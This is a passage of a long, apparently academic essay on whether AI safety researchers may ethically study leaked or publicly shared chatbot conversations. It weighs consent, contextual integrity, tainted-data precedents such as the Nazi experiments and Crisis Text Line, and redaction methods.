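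| Patreon | Did not use the data | Did not use the data | Yes, but less complete | The researchers declined |
| Ashley Madison | Yes, in at least one study | None reported | Not for the same records | Some criticism |
| OkCupid, 2016 | Their file included usernames | Yes | Data shared by the company | Condemned |
| Iron March and Gab | They promised not to | They promised not to | No equivalent | Approved by a review board |

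The clearest difference between the uses of stolen data that were condemned and those that were accepted is whether the data was republished. The Danish students had not hacked anything, but they republished personal data and drew more condemnation than researchers who worked with stolen password lists and kept them private. Thomas and colleagues also criticised the forum researchers who released private information. The same distinction applies to services that handle breached data. Have I Been Pwned tells people about their own exposure and has a good reputation, while the operators of LeakedSource, which sold access to stolen passwords, were arrested.

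Researchers treated the Patreon data differently from the far-right forum data because of whether they had another source. The Ashley Madison researchers used stolen data even though they could have asked volunteers about affairs, probably because volunteers would have given fewer honest answers. Whether researchers identified individuals mattered less than one might expect, perhaps because they did it out of public view. Using the data was also easier to justify when the people in it were officials, criminals or violent extremists, since readers could see a public interest in studying them.

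These precedents are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they show only what research communities tolerated. Many of the papers drew no objections because nobody asked how the researchers had obtained or protected the data.

Safety researchers could easily promise not to republish transcripts, and sometimes they could show that no other source would do. Separating the data from the person is much harder. A password researcher can delete every name and email address and still learn which passwords are easy to guess. But the tenant who asked a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord could be identified by her breakdown, her debts and her brother's guarantee. If a safety researcher deleted those details along with her name, they could no longer tell whether the chatbot had given her good advice, because that depends on her circumstances.

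## Did the people in the transcripts consent?

The strongest case for consent involves ChatGPT users who, in 2025, chose to share a conversation and then chose to tick a box that let search engines list it. If ticking that box did not amount to consent to research, probably nothing else in the leaks does.

### What the share buttons told users

A ChatGPT user who pressed "share" saw a window titled "Public link created". It contained a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", unticked by default, with the words "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025) reports that the line about web searches was in smaller, lighter text. OpenAI at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear". Within days its security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option,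 saying it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

Stuckey also pointed out that users had opted in twice, by choosing a chat to share and then ticking the box. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains why ticking the box was still weak evidence of intent. To understand the box, users had to know that a web address can be unguessable but still open to anyone who has it. They also had to know that "web searches" meant Google, not a search within ChatGPT, and that a website can choose which of its pages Google lists. Many people click through such windows without reading them. Willison adds that hardly anyone wants a private chat to appear on Google, so a user could reasonably conclude that the box meant something else.

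The box also existed only briefly. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI introduced it earlier in 2025, but the archived ChatGPT conversations that journalists and academics have studied date back to 2023. People who shared a chat before the box was introduced never saw it. OpenAI's help page described ordinary links as a way to share with "friends, colleagues, and collaborators", although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* also warned that anyone with the link could open it or pass it on. Some users had no audience in mind and made a link just so they could find the chat again later.

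Claude had no such box. Futurism (2026) reports that users who pressed "share" were told they were creating a "public" link that "anyone with the link can view". When shared Claude chats turned up in Google's results in July 2026, Anthropic said that users control what they share, that nobody can guess the links, and that sharing a conversation makes it publicly accessible. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reports that the company also said a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it, such as a forum.

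Critics answered that "anyone with the link" does not suggest that a conversation could appear in search results. TechSpot notes that the wording gave no clear warning of this, and Tech2 contrasts Claude's links with those of Google Docs, which generally don't become searchable just because they exist. The phrase sounds like a limit because a reader needs the link first, but it no longer limits access once a search engine shows the link to everybody.

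Anthropic used the word "public", so a careful user could have inferred that other people might see the chat. But Anthropic's own explanation weakens the claim that users published their chats, because a user may have sent a link to one colleague, who then posted it on a forum. Anthropic could also have asked search engines to exclude the pages from the start, and TechSpot infers that it did so only after the exposure.

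Anthropic's current help page, *Public links for shared chats*, states that every shared page now carries that request, and advises users to "treat a public link as public" even if they send it to one person. The default has also changed. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, users now normally invite named people by email, and a forwarded invitation won't open for anyone else. Someone who chooses a public link instead is making a much better-informed choice than users did in July 2026.

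Even plain wording doesn't guarantee that people understand. In August 2025 Meta's AI app offered to share a conversation "to the public feed so anyone can see it and engage". Willison thought this wording was clear but warned that Meta might have rewritten it recently. Meta has argued that sharing takes several steps (Raicu, *Prompt Privacy*), but many users had posted to the feed unknowingly.

### Four things a user might have agreed to

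Someone who presses "share" may be willing to show a conversation to one person but not to make it public, let researchers study it, or let them release it in a dataset.

Agreeing to one of these doesn't mean agreeing to the next. A man who posts a funny exchange with a chatbot accepts that strangers will laugh at it, but he may object if a psychiatrist's team codes it as a sign of mania. People can also agree to study without agreeing to publication. The volunteers who donated their chat logs to research on delusions gave a university team thousands of messages that they would presumably never have put online. Release, unlike study, can't be reversed, because a team can delete its own copy if a participant changes her mind but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

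| How the conversation got out | Showing one person | Publishing to everyone | Being studied | Being in a released dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT link, search box ticked | Yes | Yes, if the user understood the box | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |
| Other ChatGPT links, and Claude links | Usually | Doubtful | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |
| Grok link, with no disclaimer | Usually | No | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |
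| Exposed database or hack | No | No | At most by the operator, under its terms | No |
| Tracker or reseller | No | No | No | No |
| WildChat, for comparison | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Users whose words reach a tracker may have clicked "accept all" on a cookie notice, but few would expect that to cover what they type to a chatbot. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined nine chatbot services on the web and on phones. Trackers received titles, prompts and screenshots. Some services also left the conversation's web page open, so a tracker that received the address could read the entire exchange.

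No leak route belongs in the third or fourth column of the table. ShareChat had approval from an ethics review board to collect shared links, but the users had at most agreed to publication. Anyone who defends such a project therefore has to argue that publication is enough, or that researchers may sometimes proceed without consent.

### Privacy as the norms of a setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. She rejects the division of information into private and public. The argument that publication is enough relies on that division, since it lets anyone do anything with a conversation once it is public. In Nissenbaum's theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and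 on what terms. Those terms, which she calls the transmission principle, might be confidentiality, consent or payment.

Suppose the tenant who was behind on her rent sends her chat to her sister through a shared link, with the unspoken understanding that her sister won't share it. If a researcher finds the same link in an archive, the words and the person they describe are the same, but the recipient and the terms are different. Contextual integrity explains why the tenant could feel wronged even though anyone could open the page.

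Contextual integrity is harder to apply where a setting has no settled norms. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may repeat, but only a few years to decide whether a chatbot is more like a doctor, a diary or a search engine. Norms can also be worth changing. A norm that kept every outsider from reading chatbot conversations would protect the tenant's privacy, but it would also hide failures that could hurt the next tenant. We can use the theory to identify what changed between the two readings of her chat, but someone still has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

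### What chatbot users think of research

One way to find the norms is to ask users. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, did so in a study for the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. They recruited 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States and gave each of them 30 vignettes, short scenarios in which somebody received the participant's own ChatGPT conversations. The software varied seven details at random:

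- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a university computer scientist
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose, such as advertising, a public dataset for AI research, or studying the risks of AI to society
- which conversations they received
- whether the user had been asked beforehand, only informed, or neither
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether personal details had been removed.

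Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 judgements on each question. The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern, on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral.

Only the last three details made a detectable difference. Ratings of appropriateness fell by 4.2 points if nobody had informed the user, by 2.0 if personal details remained, and by 1.4 if the conversations were not anonymised. Users who were informed but not asked gave almost the same ratings as users who were asked.

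The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. Studying the risks of AI scored 0.4 points higher than improving the user's experience, with a standard error of 1.1, so any real advantage is unlikely to exceed three points. Safety researchers therefore can't assume that users will make an exception for a good cause. Following all three safeguards would not have persuaded most people either. The estimates add up to a predicted rating of about 43, still below neutral, for a university computer scientist who studies AI risks, asks first and removes all identifying details.

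There are reasons to be cautious about these results. It is surprising that people saw no difference between a hospital and a big technology company, and *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) cites earlier evidence that people distrust commercial uses of health data more than pure research. Participants may also have started to skim the 30 near-identical paragraphs, which would shrink every effect. The sample of Tran and colleagues had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole. None of the vignettes mentioned a leak, and one in which the researcher got the conversations from a hacker might have scored even lower.

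Although 82 per cent of the same participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47 per cent had asked ChatGPT for health advice and 27 per cent for mental health support. People can share such things and still care about privacy, just as patients can tell doctors embarrassing things because they need help, without being willing to tell a stranger.

### Crisis Text Line

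Operators often point to their terms of service, which users accept before they start. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose trained volunteers text with people in distress, found this to be a weak defence. It replied to every first message with a link to its terms, which allowed it to share data. In 2016 it began giving selected academics access to conversations without identifying details. The charity promised that there would be no commercial use ("Never ever ever"), and the academics needed approval from an ethics review board.

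In January 2018 the charity licensed the same kind of data to Loris.ai, a company it had created to sell customer-service software. *Politico* reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. The charity at first defended it, stressing that the data was anonymous, but ended it three days later. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line promised to make clearer what people were consenting to. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that a privacy expert had told *Politico* the charity might have legal consent even if texters had not fully understood what they were agreeing to.

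The technology scholar danah boyd (2022), who was on the charity's board, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that she knew texters "were not consenting to be studied" and that no one would read the terms. She had generally opposed research on private data that companies hold, but she supported it here because its findings could improve counsellors' training and so help the next person in crisis. The charity vetted each proposal, gave researchers only redacted data under contract, and let texters erase their conversations by sending a codeword.

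The case is weaker evidence against research than against relying on terms of service, because most of the anger was about money. EPIC (2022), an American privacy group, had supported the sharing with academics but held that no statement in the terms could excuse commercial use. A university team studying leaked transcripts would be closer to the academic use EPIC supported. A safety team at an AI company might not be, especially if its employer could use the same transcripts to improve a product.

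WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* suggests imagining that the charity had told texters at the start of the conversation that it would use their words to help a for-profit company. The same exercise works for chatbots. If the tenant had read "strangers may obtain this conversation and study it" before typing, she might have asked for a template letter and left out the breakdown.

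### People who could not have agreed

The tenant can't consent for the brother she mentions, and many other transcripts describe people besides the user. The ChatGPT conversations on Google contained highly specific descriptions of users' friends and relatives, according to Ars Technica. Some of the Claude chats appeared to include transcripts of private exchanges that users had pasted in.

Datasets collected with consent have this problem too, because WildChat's users could not consent for their relatives any more than the tenant can. But the users knew about publication and could leave their relatives out. Even organisations that think hard about consent can overlook the less obvious people in a conversation. *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024) is by a former Crisis Text Line volunteer whose own messages are in the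 shared data. The charity did not publish terms for its volunteers until October 2022, years after the sharing began.

Children can't give informed consent on their own, so research that involves them usually needs a parent's permission. The parents who bought Bondu's talking toy may have accepted its terms, but they did not agree to let outsiders read what their children told it. In a general chatbot's leaked database, researchers often can't tell who is a child. They can delete conversations that mention school or a young age, but some children's conversations will remain, and the deletions will remove transcripts needed to study how chatbots treat children. Recruiting families is a better way to study that, even though it is slow.

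Users in crisis are usually adults who could consent on another day, but someone asking a chatbot about suicide isn't weighing up a privacy policy. Eysenbach describes a 2024 paper which argues that removing names isn't enough to justify skipping consent when research involves people with mental health problems or other vulnerable groups. Its other conditions for doing so include producing socially valuable knowledge, being open about how the data is used, giving the people affected a say in the design, and letting them withdraw. A team with leaked transcripts could meet the first two. It could also consult people who have been through similar crises, though not the users in the transcripts.

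Letting people withdraw is harder, but it is partly possible for shared links. A user who switches off a link has done what the interface allows to take the conversation back, but archived copies survive. Researchers could exclude every archived conversation whose original page no longer opens. They would lose some data unnecessarily, because some pages will have disappeared for other reasons, but they would respect the decision of the many users who did switch off their links.

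### Asking afterwards

Researchers could in theory contact the people in a leak and ask for their consent. With shared links, they usually don't know whom to contact, because ChatGPT's links leave out the user's name by default. They would have to identify a user before they could ask to study her conversation anonymously.

Exposed databases may contain email addresses, so researchers could write to people and ask for consent, but the request itself could do harm. A message from a stranger who has read someone's conversations about suicide could frighten them, and it would look much like the start of a blackmail attempt. A partner might open it first. If the operator never told its customers about the leak, they would also learn of it from the researcher's request.

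That last effect also has a benefit. Once the two Grok users whom *Forbes* traced knew about the exposure, they could try to have the pages removed. People may have a stronger interest in hearing about a leak than in being asked about the research. The operator is better placed than researchers to tell them, since it already has their addresses and they know its name. In the same message, it could invite them to take part in a study, then give researchers only the records of people who agreed. Part of the leaked dataset would then be covered by consent, although the people who agreed would probably differ from those who didn't.

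Telling people only after the work is finished can make matters worse. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly used a chatbot to argue with members of a Reddit forum. When the moderators found out, they asked for an apology and for the research not to be published. A team reading old transcripts doesn't deceive people directly, as those researchers did, but the moderators' reaction shows that late disclosure may achieve little.

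### Doing without consent

Ethics review boards routinely let researchers study records without seeking consent when the data no longer identifies people, as Eysenbach explains. The reasoning is that consent is meant to protect people from harm and let them decide what happens to them. If a study could hardly harm anyone and asking would be impractical, requiring consent does little to protect participants and may deprive other people of useful knowledge. Some defenders add that people who use a free service implicitly accept research in exchange. This is a poor argument for chatbots, because users rarely read the terms and many pay.

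The main argument is much better, and part of it applies to leaked transcripts. Asking millions of users, or anonymous ones, for consent is impracticable. But that doesn't show that researchers couldn't recruit other people instead.

Low risk is harder to establish. Crisis Text Line redacted its data before sharing it, but boyd accepted that someone might still identify a texter, and the charity used contracts to forbid researchers from trying. It could set these terms because it held the records, chose who saw them and could cut off access. Nobody has that control over a leaked dataset. A researcher can promise to handle the data responsibly, but other people may have the same file without having made that promise.

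A waiver of consent also assumes that people's wishes are unknown. Researchers can rely on one when they were unable to get an answer, but they shouldn't use it to override an answer people gave. Customers who switched on a no-retention setting have refused, and so has anyone who deleted a shared link. This holds whatever the legal rules on waivers, which differ between countries.

The case for waiving consent is therefore strongest when a study uses shared links that still open, avoids intimate subjects and releases no transcripts. Such a study might count how often chatbots invent references when people ask for help with essays. The case is weakest for a companion app's stolen database, whose users never showed their conversations to anybody. Most of the questions that safety researchers want leaked data to answer, such as how chatbots respond to delusions or suicidal thoughts, involve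 the people whose agreement is hardest to presume.

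## Is it wrong to use data that someone else obtained wrongly?

Suppose a research team has a file of stolen chatbot conversations. The people in it never agreed to be studied, and the team did not steal the file, pay for it or ask anyone to get it. Whether the team may study the file is a new form of an old question about tainted data, which is information someone obtained by doing wrong. Doctors and ethicists have argued over that question for decades, and their main example is Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners.

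### The debate over Nazi medical experiments

In 1988 Robert Pozos, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota who studied hypothermia, asked the bioethicist Arthur Caplan about using results from experiments at the Dachau concentration camp. According to Caplan's *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (2021), Nazi scientists kept 300 to 400 prisoners in tanks of icy water or naked in freezing weather, tested ways of rewarming some of them, and killed about 80. They hoped to help German pilots who came down in cold seas, according to BBC Science Focus' *Forbidden medicine*. Pozos's own volunteers never got nearly as cold, so he had no other data on the temperatures at which people die.

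Gillam (2015), in *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, notes that other scientists had already cited the results in papers from the 1950s to the 1980s without indicating their origin. When Pozos proposed to publish the data openly, the *New England Journal of Medicine* turned him down. The US Environmental Protection Agency also decided against using Nazi data on phosgene, a poison gas, although the data might have helped people accidentally exposed to it.

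Those who would allow some use disagree about how much good it must do. The AMA, the main association of American doctors, sets the strictest test in its code of ethics. It requires that rigorous analysis has validated the data, that no other such data exists, and that lives would "certainly be lost" without it. Caplan would also accept use that prevents disability or intense suffering, if there is no other way, but he rejects national security as a reason. *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) reports that Pozos changed his mind and by 1992 thought that scientists should have access to the data but should not cite it, and that he kept it out of his own work.

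Some people try to avoid the question by calling the data worthless. Farahani and Janhonen cite Halpin's *A history of concern* (2008), a University of Sydney thesis, for the criticism that many of the experiments were unscientific. Results from starved prisoners may not apply to healthy people, and nobody can ethically repeat the experiments to check. Gillam replies that cruelty doesn't guarantee bad science, and that some of the data is sound enough to use. Farahani and Janhonen also point out that critics object to what people do with the numbers, so those who argue that numbers are morally neutral wherever they come from miss the objection.

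The comparison with chatbot leaks is imperfect, most obviously because the Nazi experiments were a far graver wrong. They had more than 15,000 confirmed victims, and the true number is probably over twice that, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* reports that survivors were often seriously disabled for life. Chatbot users wrote their messages freely, for their own purposes, and were wronged only when the messages leaked. A benefit too small to justify using the Dachau results might therefore be enough to justify using a leaked transcript.

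In two other ways, using leaked transcripts is harder to defend than using the hypothermia data. First, a researcher who reads a stolen confession invades its author's privacy, as the thief did, whereas reading a table of body temperatures doesn't repeat the harm of freezing people. Second, safety researchers more often have an alternative, because they can question a chatbot whenever they like, while Pozos had no ethical way to get his data.

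### Complicity after the fact

The broadest argument against using tainted data is that it makes the user an accomplice:

1. Anyone who knowingly benefits from a wrong shares the guilt for it.
2. A team that studies stolen conversations knowingly benefits from the theft.
3. The team therefore shares the guilt.

The first premise is too broad. Gillam points out that murder victims sometimes become organ donors and that nobody objects. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* likewise argues that a causal link to past wrongdoing does not make current research unethical, and that researchers ought to accept the benefits when they are large enough.

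Farahani and Janhonen offer a narrower version, drawing on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who listed nine ways of sharing in someone else's wrong. Two of them apply here: flattery, which would mean treating the wrongdoer's work as respectable, and failing to denounce the wrong. A team can avoid both by explaining how the data got out and condemning it, although the condemnation may seem insincere from people who are about to use the data. *Nazi Data* describes a hypothetical hypothermia researcher, Dr A, who believes the Dachau results are reliable but is appalled that readers might link his own report to crimes against humanity.

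Catholic ethics also distinguishes degrees of distance from a wrong. The Vatican accepted that people could take COVID-19 vaccines connected with cell lines from aborted foetuses, because a patient is so remote from the abortion. Farahani and Janhonen think that a researcher who deliberately picks tainted data is much closer to the wrong. By the same reasoning, a team that uses leaked data to make a chatbot safer has to justify that choice, but people who later use the chatbot are not to blame.

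A research team is complicit in a leak if it paid the thief or asked for more files. A team that had no part in the leak doesn't become complicit by choosing to use a leaked file, because nothing it does now can assist a theft that is already over.

A team that collects conversations itself is responsible for any wrong done in collecting them. Waldek and colleagues contrast the students who scraped OkCupid with researchers who used the Ashley Madison data long after other people had stolen it. A team that scrapes shared chatbot links is in the students' position.

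### Encouraging the next leak

Another argument concerns future leaks:

1. People are more likely to leak data if they expect others to value it.
2. Published studies show that researchers value leaked conversations.
3. Such studies will therefore lead to more leaks.

Whether the first premise holds depends on who leaks and why. Many chatbot leaks, including those through misconfigured storage and search engines, had no leaker to encourage. A reseller who logs prompts wants to train a model or find a password, so a journal article gives him no extra reason to log them. A hacker who publishes a whole database to embarrass a company wants an audience, and might take academic interest as approval. Poor and Davidson worried about this in the case of the Patreon hack.

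Other researchers are the most likely to respond to demand for leaked data. Someone who discovers an exposed database needs only a few records to prove to its operator that it is exposed. If universities start asking for samples, the discoverer will have a reason to copy a million. In ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, the bioethicist Marcello Ienca argues for openness about where data came from, partly so that other scientists don't feel driven to steal their own.

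The encouragement argument is therefore weak for accidental leaks and much stronger when researchers deal directly with the people who obtain the data. A team can largely answer it by refusing to pay for data, commission a search for it, or accept it from anyone still collecting it.

### Violating the victims again

Post (1991), in *The echo of Nuremberg*, opposed the use of unethically obtained data and argued from the rights of Holocaust victims. Using such data without consent, in Post's words, is "to violate the violated anew". For transcripts, the argument would be:

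1. People have a right to decide who reads their private conversations.
2. A leak overrides that right, and every later reader overrides it again.
3. A researcher who reads leaked conversations without consent therefore wrongs the users, even if they never find out.

Waldek and colleagues reply that contacting the people in their far-right data would have done more harm than leaving them alone. That is a good reason not to ask permission, but using the data without it may still wrong those people. A team could avoid both the harm and the possible wrong by not using the data. Gillam considers the simple utilitarian reply that the dead can't be harmed any further, but most chatbot users in the leaks are presumably alive.

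Under Gillam's own test, using the data may be acceptable if society has broadly done what it owes the victims. Society should recognise the wrong, try to punish those responsible, compensate people who still suffer, and never whitewash what happened. Most chatbot leaks would fail this test, since many users have never learned that strangers can read their conversations.

Farahani and Janhonen describe the view of the philosopher Carol Quinn, who connects dignity with control over one's own life and argues that victims, or their relatives and representatives, must control the data. Farahani and Janhonen propose doing this through an institute under UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, with victims' representatives on the board that approves each use. A chatbot study could have a similar panel of people whose conversations were leaked and who come forward, or people who have had similar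 conversations. The panel would need the power to refuse use of the data, and even then it would only be a substitute for letting each user decide.

This argument is harder to answer than the other objections, but it has limits. It applies most clearly when a person reads the conversations, and less clearly when a program counts phrases without anyone reading them. Urgent needs can also outweigh rights. For example, a paramedic may search an unconscious man's phone to find out what he has taken. The man still has a right to privacy, but his life matters more. A researcher would need a comparably serious reason.

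### Trust in research

Scientists need people to volunteer for studies and believe the results. If the public sees scientists using stolen personal data, fewer people may do either, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of any single study. Farahani and Janhonen present this as a rule-utilitarian argument, in which an act is judged by what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. Ienca similarly warns in EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?* that using hacked data could undermine public trust in science.

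There isn't much evidence for the prediction. Researchers have worked on stolen passwords for years without any obvious loss of public confidence, while the OkCupid release caused an outcry. People might also lose trust in scientists who had evidence of a dangerous product and ignored it.

In research on delusions, the best long conversations come from people who donate them, and a scandal over stolen chats could put donors off. A team might then gain one biased dataset and lose a better source. Keeping the use of stolen chats secret would only postpone the scandal, and Gillam objects to solving a moral problem by deception. The trust argument is good enough to rule out secret or trivial uses, but it doesn't show that an open and important study would do more harm than good.

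### "The data is already out"

People who favour using leaked data often start from its availability:

1. Strangers can already read the conversations.
2. A study exposes nothing that was not exposed before.
3. Research that adds no harm is permissible.
4. The study is therefore permissible.

The second premise is often false. The exposed stores at Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai went offline after researchers reported them. A team that keeps a copy of such a store prolongs an exposure that might otherwise have ended. A study can also make data easier to find. Suppose 50 people hold a stolen file, and 5,000 people read a paper that names it. If one per cent of those readers obtain a copy, the number of people with the file doubles.

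Waldek and colleagues think the OkCupid students, who relied on this argument, confused accessible data with data that was public by nature.

The second premise is most plausible for shared conversations that have sat in a permanent archive for years, provided the team neither releases them nor tells readers where to look. The third premise depends on the assumption that research is wrong only if it adds harm. Anyone who accepts Post's argument will reject that assumption even in these cases, because a reader can wrong someone without making the conversation more public. The argument built on these premises therefore removes at most one objection to the study and gives no reason to do it.

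### The people it could protect

That reason has to come from the study's benefits. If leaked conversations reveal a dangerous failure, and a developer fixes it because of the study, researchers may protect far more people than they intrude on. Utilitarians see little difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, so they would count refusing to study the conversations as a second harm, in addition to the leak.

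However, each "if" has to hold for the study in question. Safety researchers already knew about the failures found so far in leaked transcripts, and there is only weak evidence that the leaks led developers to change their models' behaviour.

Farahani and Janhonen suggest requiring a minimum expected benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life weighted by its quality, with full health counting as 1. Suppose a change to a chatbot would prevent one suicide, and the person would then live another 50 years at a quality of 0.8. The change is worth 40 QALYs. A study with a one in 1,000 chance of bringing the change about has an expected benefit of 0.04 QALYs, or about two weeks of healthy life. If the change would prevent 100 such deaths, the expected benefit is 4 QALYs.

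The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether anyone will act on the findings. A team can improve its case by getting a developer or regulator to agree in advance to consider them. The calculation also leaves out the intrusion on the people in the data, so whoever sets the minimum has to decide how large a health benefit would justify that intrusion.

Hardly any safety study could meet the AMA's requirement that lives would certainly be lost without the data. Caplan's test is more realistic, and might allow a study of how chatbots respond to psychosis or suicidal thoughts if no other data would do. In that form, the benefit argument is the strongest reason for using leaked conversations, but it can justify only particular studies.

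### Others already exploit it

AI companies study their users' conversations, marketers collect what trackers send them, and criminals search stolen files for passwords and secrets. Researchers who refuse to use leaked conversations don't stop any of this. On this view, they only ensure that the public learns less than these groups do.

Caplan found that armed forces in many countries had used the Dachau hypothermia results, but he didn't accept their reasons. The fact that some people exploit a wrong doesn't justify others doing the same. The public also has some information already, since researchers can publish what they learn from WildChat and donated logs.

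A company can examine all its traffic, but outsiders can't check what it reports. This imbalance makes some findings from leaked data more valuable, which strengthens the argument from benefits. It doesn't justify using the data for a study that would have little benefit anyway.

### Ienca and Vayena's conditions

According to EPFL, Ienca and his colleague Effy Vayena consider research with hacked data unethical by default but allow exceptions after a formal ethics assessment. Their definition of hacked data requires illicit access to a computer or network, so it covers break-ins, may cover exposed databases, and probably doesn't cover shared links. Waldek and colleagues applied Ienca and Vayena's six conditions to the far-right sites, and most of the conditions make sense for all three kinds of leak.

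| Condition | How it applies to transcripts |
|---|---|
| Conventional methods could not supply the data | Rules out questions that tests, volunteers or consented corpora could answer |
| The benefits clearly outweigh the harms | Favours research on serious failures that someone is able to fix |
| People give explicit, informed consent where possible | Rarely possible without identifying or alarming them |
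| The team records how and where it got the data | Simple for an archived page, difficult for a file that has passed through many hands |
| The team protects privacy, even if the leak included names | Harder for long conversations, whose details may identify someone |
| An ethics review board approves the project | Applies even to public data, which boards often don't review |

According to The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021), researchers who can't get consent should go ahead only if the risk is minimal and the benefits are obvious. Studies of transcripts that meet one of these requirements tend not to meet the other. Counting the references an AI invented while helping with essays would put few people at risk but do limited good. A study of suicidal users could do a great deal of good, but people could be badly hurt if its data leaked again.

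Ienca told ETH News that a project must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already has. Taken literally, this would forbid nearly every study, because each copy on a university's computer is one more that someone could steal. A board would have to read it as forbidding any appreciable increase in risk. It might then allow a study that analyzes the data on one secure machine and deletes the file afterwards.

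Readers need to know where leaked data came from to judge whether it is genuine, but an exact description may lead them to the leaked file. The team could give the full details to the review board and tell readers only the type of service and how and when the data leaked. Waldek and colleagues warn that researchers may be able to spot changes a hacker made to a dataset, but will find it harder to tell what the hacker left out. The published details should therefore include any known gaps.

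### Leaks that expose companies and leaks that expose users

Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, advise researchers to start from the process by which data became public. This distinguishes a hack from a shared link, but not two files that got out in the same way. For example, an intruder might take from an AI company both an internal report showing that managers knew their chatbot encouraged delusions and the conversations of 10,000 users.

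The report exposes how an institution behaved, as some of the WikiLeaks documents did, while the conversations expose private people, as the Ashley Madison records did. Post's argument applies fully to the conversations but has little force for the report, because a company has no private life and the public has a strong interest in what its managers knew. Yet the conversations may be better evidence about the chatbot than the report, because they record what it told people.

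A team might try to resolve the conflict by studying only the chatbot's replies. This could work for some questions, because a program can search the replies for bomb-making instructions or claims to be conscious and show the researcher only the matching sentences.

Other failures depend on what the user wrote. "Trust your instincts" is dangerous advice for someone who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him, though it would be harmless for someone choosing a paint colour. The replies also repeat users' private details, as the chatbot's letter for the tenant would.

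Researchers could instead read a few dozen leaked conversations, invent new ones that follow the same pattern, and test current chatbots on those. They would publish only evidence about the chatbots, and anyone could repeat the test. They would still intrude on a few dozen people, though not thousands, and they could not learn from the test how often real users receive the same replies.

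## What further harm can the research do, and can redaction prevent it?

A study can harm people whose conversations were leaked even if the researchers had no part in the leak. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, argue that ethical reasoning should start with the public availability of data, and that researchers should draw as little extra attention to exposed information as possible. They were writing about a public repository of scientific papers, whose authors often don't realise that outsiders can read the comments left in their source files. Leaked conversations are usually far more intimate than those comments.

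### How a study can make a leak worse

Every study makes more copies of the leaked conversations. A team downloads the file, moves it to a server and backs it up, and a program that crashes may write part of a conversation into an error log. The analysis also creates information that was not in the leak, such as a list of users who show signs of psychosis or have exposed a password.

Teams that use a commercial AI model to read transcripts send the text to another company. Yan and colleagues ran the ShareChat conversations through OpenAI's moderation service to look for toxic content. OpenAI already had the ChatGPT conversations, but the check also gave it people's conversations with Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. That probably did little harm, because the pages were public. Sending another company text from an exposed database would matter more, especially since Dragos caught hackers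 reading prompts at three hosting providers.

One distinctive quoted sentence may be enough for a reader to find the rest of its conversation, if the conversation survives in an archive or the reader has the leaked file. Researchers often quote anyway. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of 727 studies of Reddit, in which 28.5 per cent quoted users word for word and 6.1 per cent mentioned consent.

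A detailed account of how the team found its transcripts may help someone else collect them for worse reasons. Experts disagree about how much to reveal. Pennekamp and colleagues compared three teams that had searched the same repository for private information, and the teams decided differently about releasing their tools.

Reading the material can also distress the researchers. Someone who spends weeks labelling conversations about suicide or child abuse may need shorter shifts, support and the freedom to stop, and a student may be afraid to ask for these. A program can filter out material that no one needs to read to answer the research question.

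### A study of private information in 100,342 conversations

*Chatbot Confessions* shows how far a careful team can limit these harms. In August 2025, Mollaeefar and colleagues collected 102,627 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They were able to analyse 100,342 of them to find out how much private information users had disclosed, and at what point in the conversation.

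Their software first deleted the chatbots' replies, which might contain made-up examples, such as email addresses. It then searched the users' messages for information with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, and replaced each item with a label and a code computed from the original. The same phone number therefore always got the same replacement.

A language model then looked for disclosures that have no fixed format, such as an illness or an employer, using a list of 44 types of private information. It scored each disclosure from 1 to 4 for sensitivity, for how directly it identified someone, and for whether the user had revealed an actual value. A question about the format of social security numbers would therefore get a lower risk rating than a user's own number. The software split conversations longer than 20,000 characters into pieces and combined the results.

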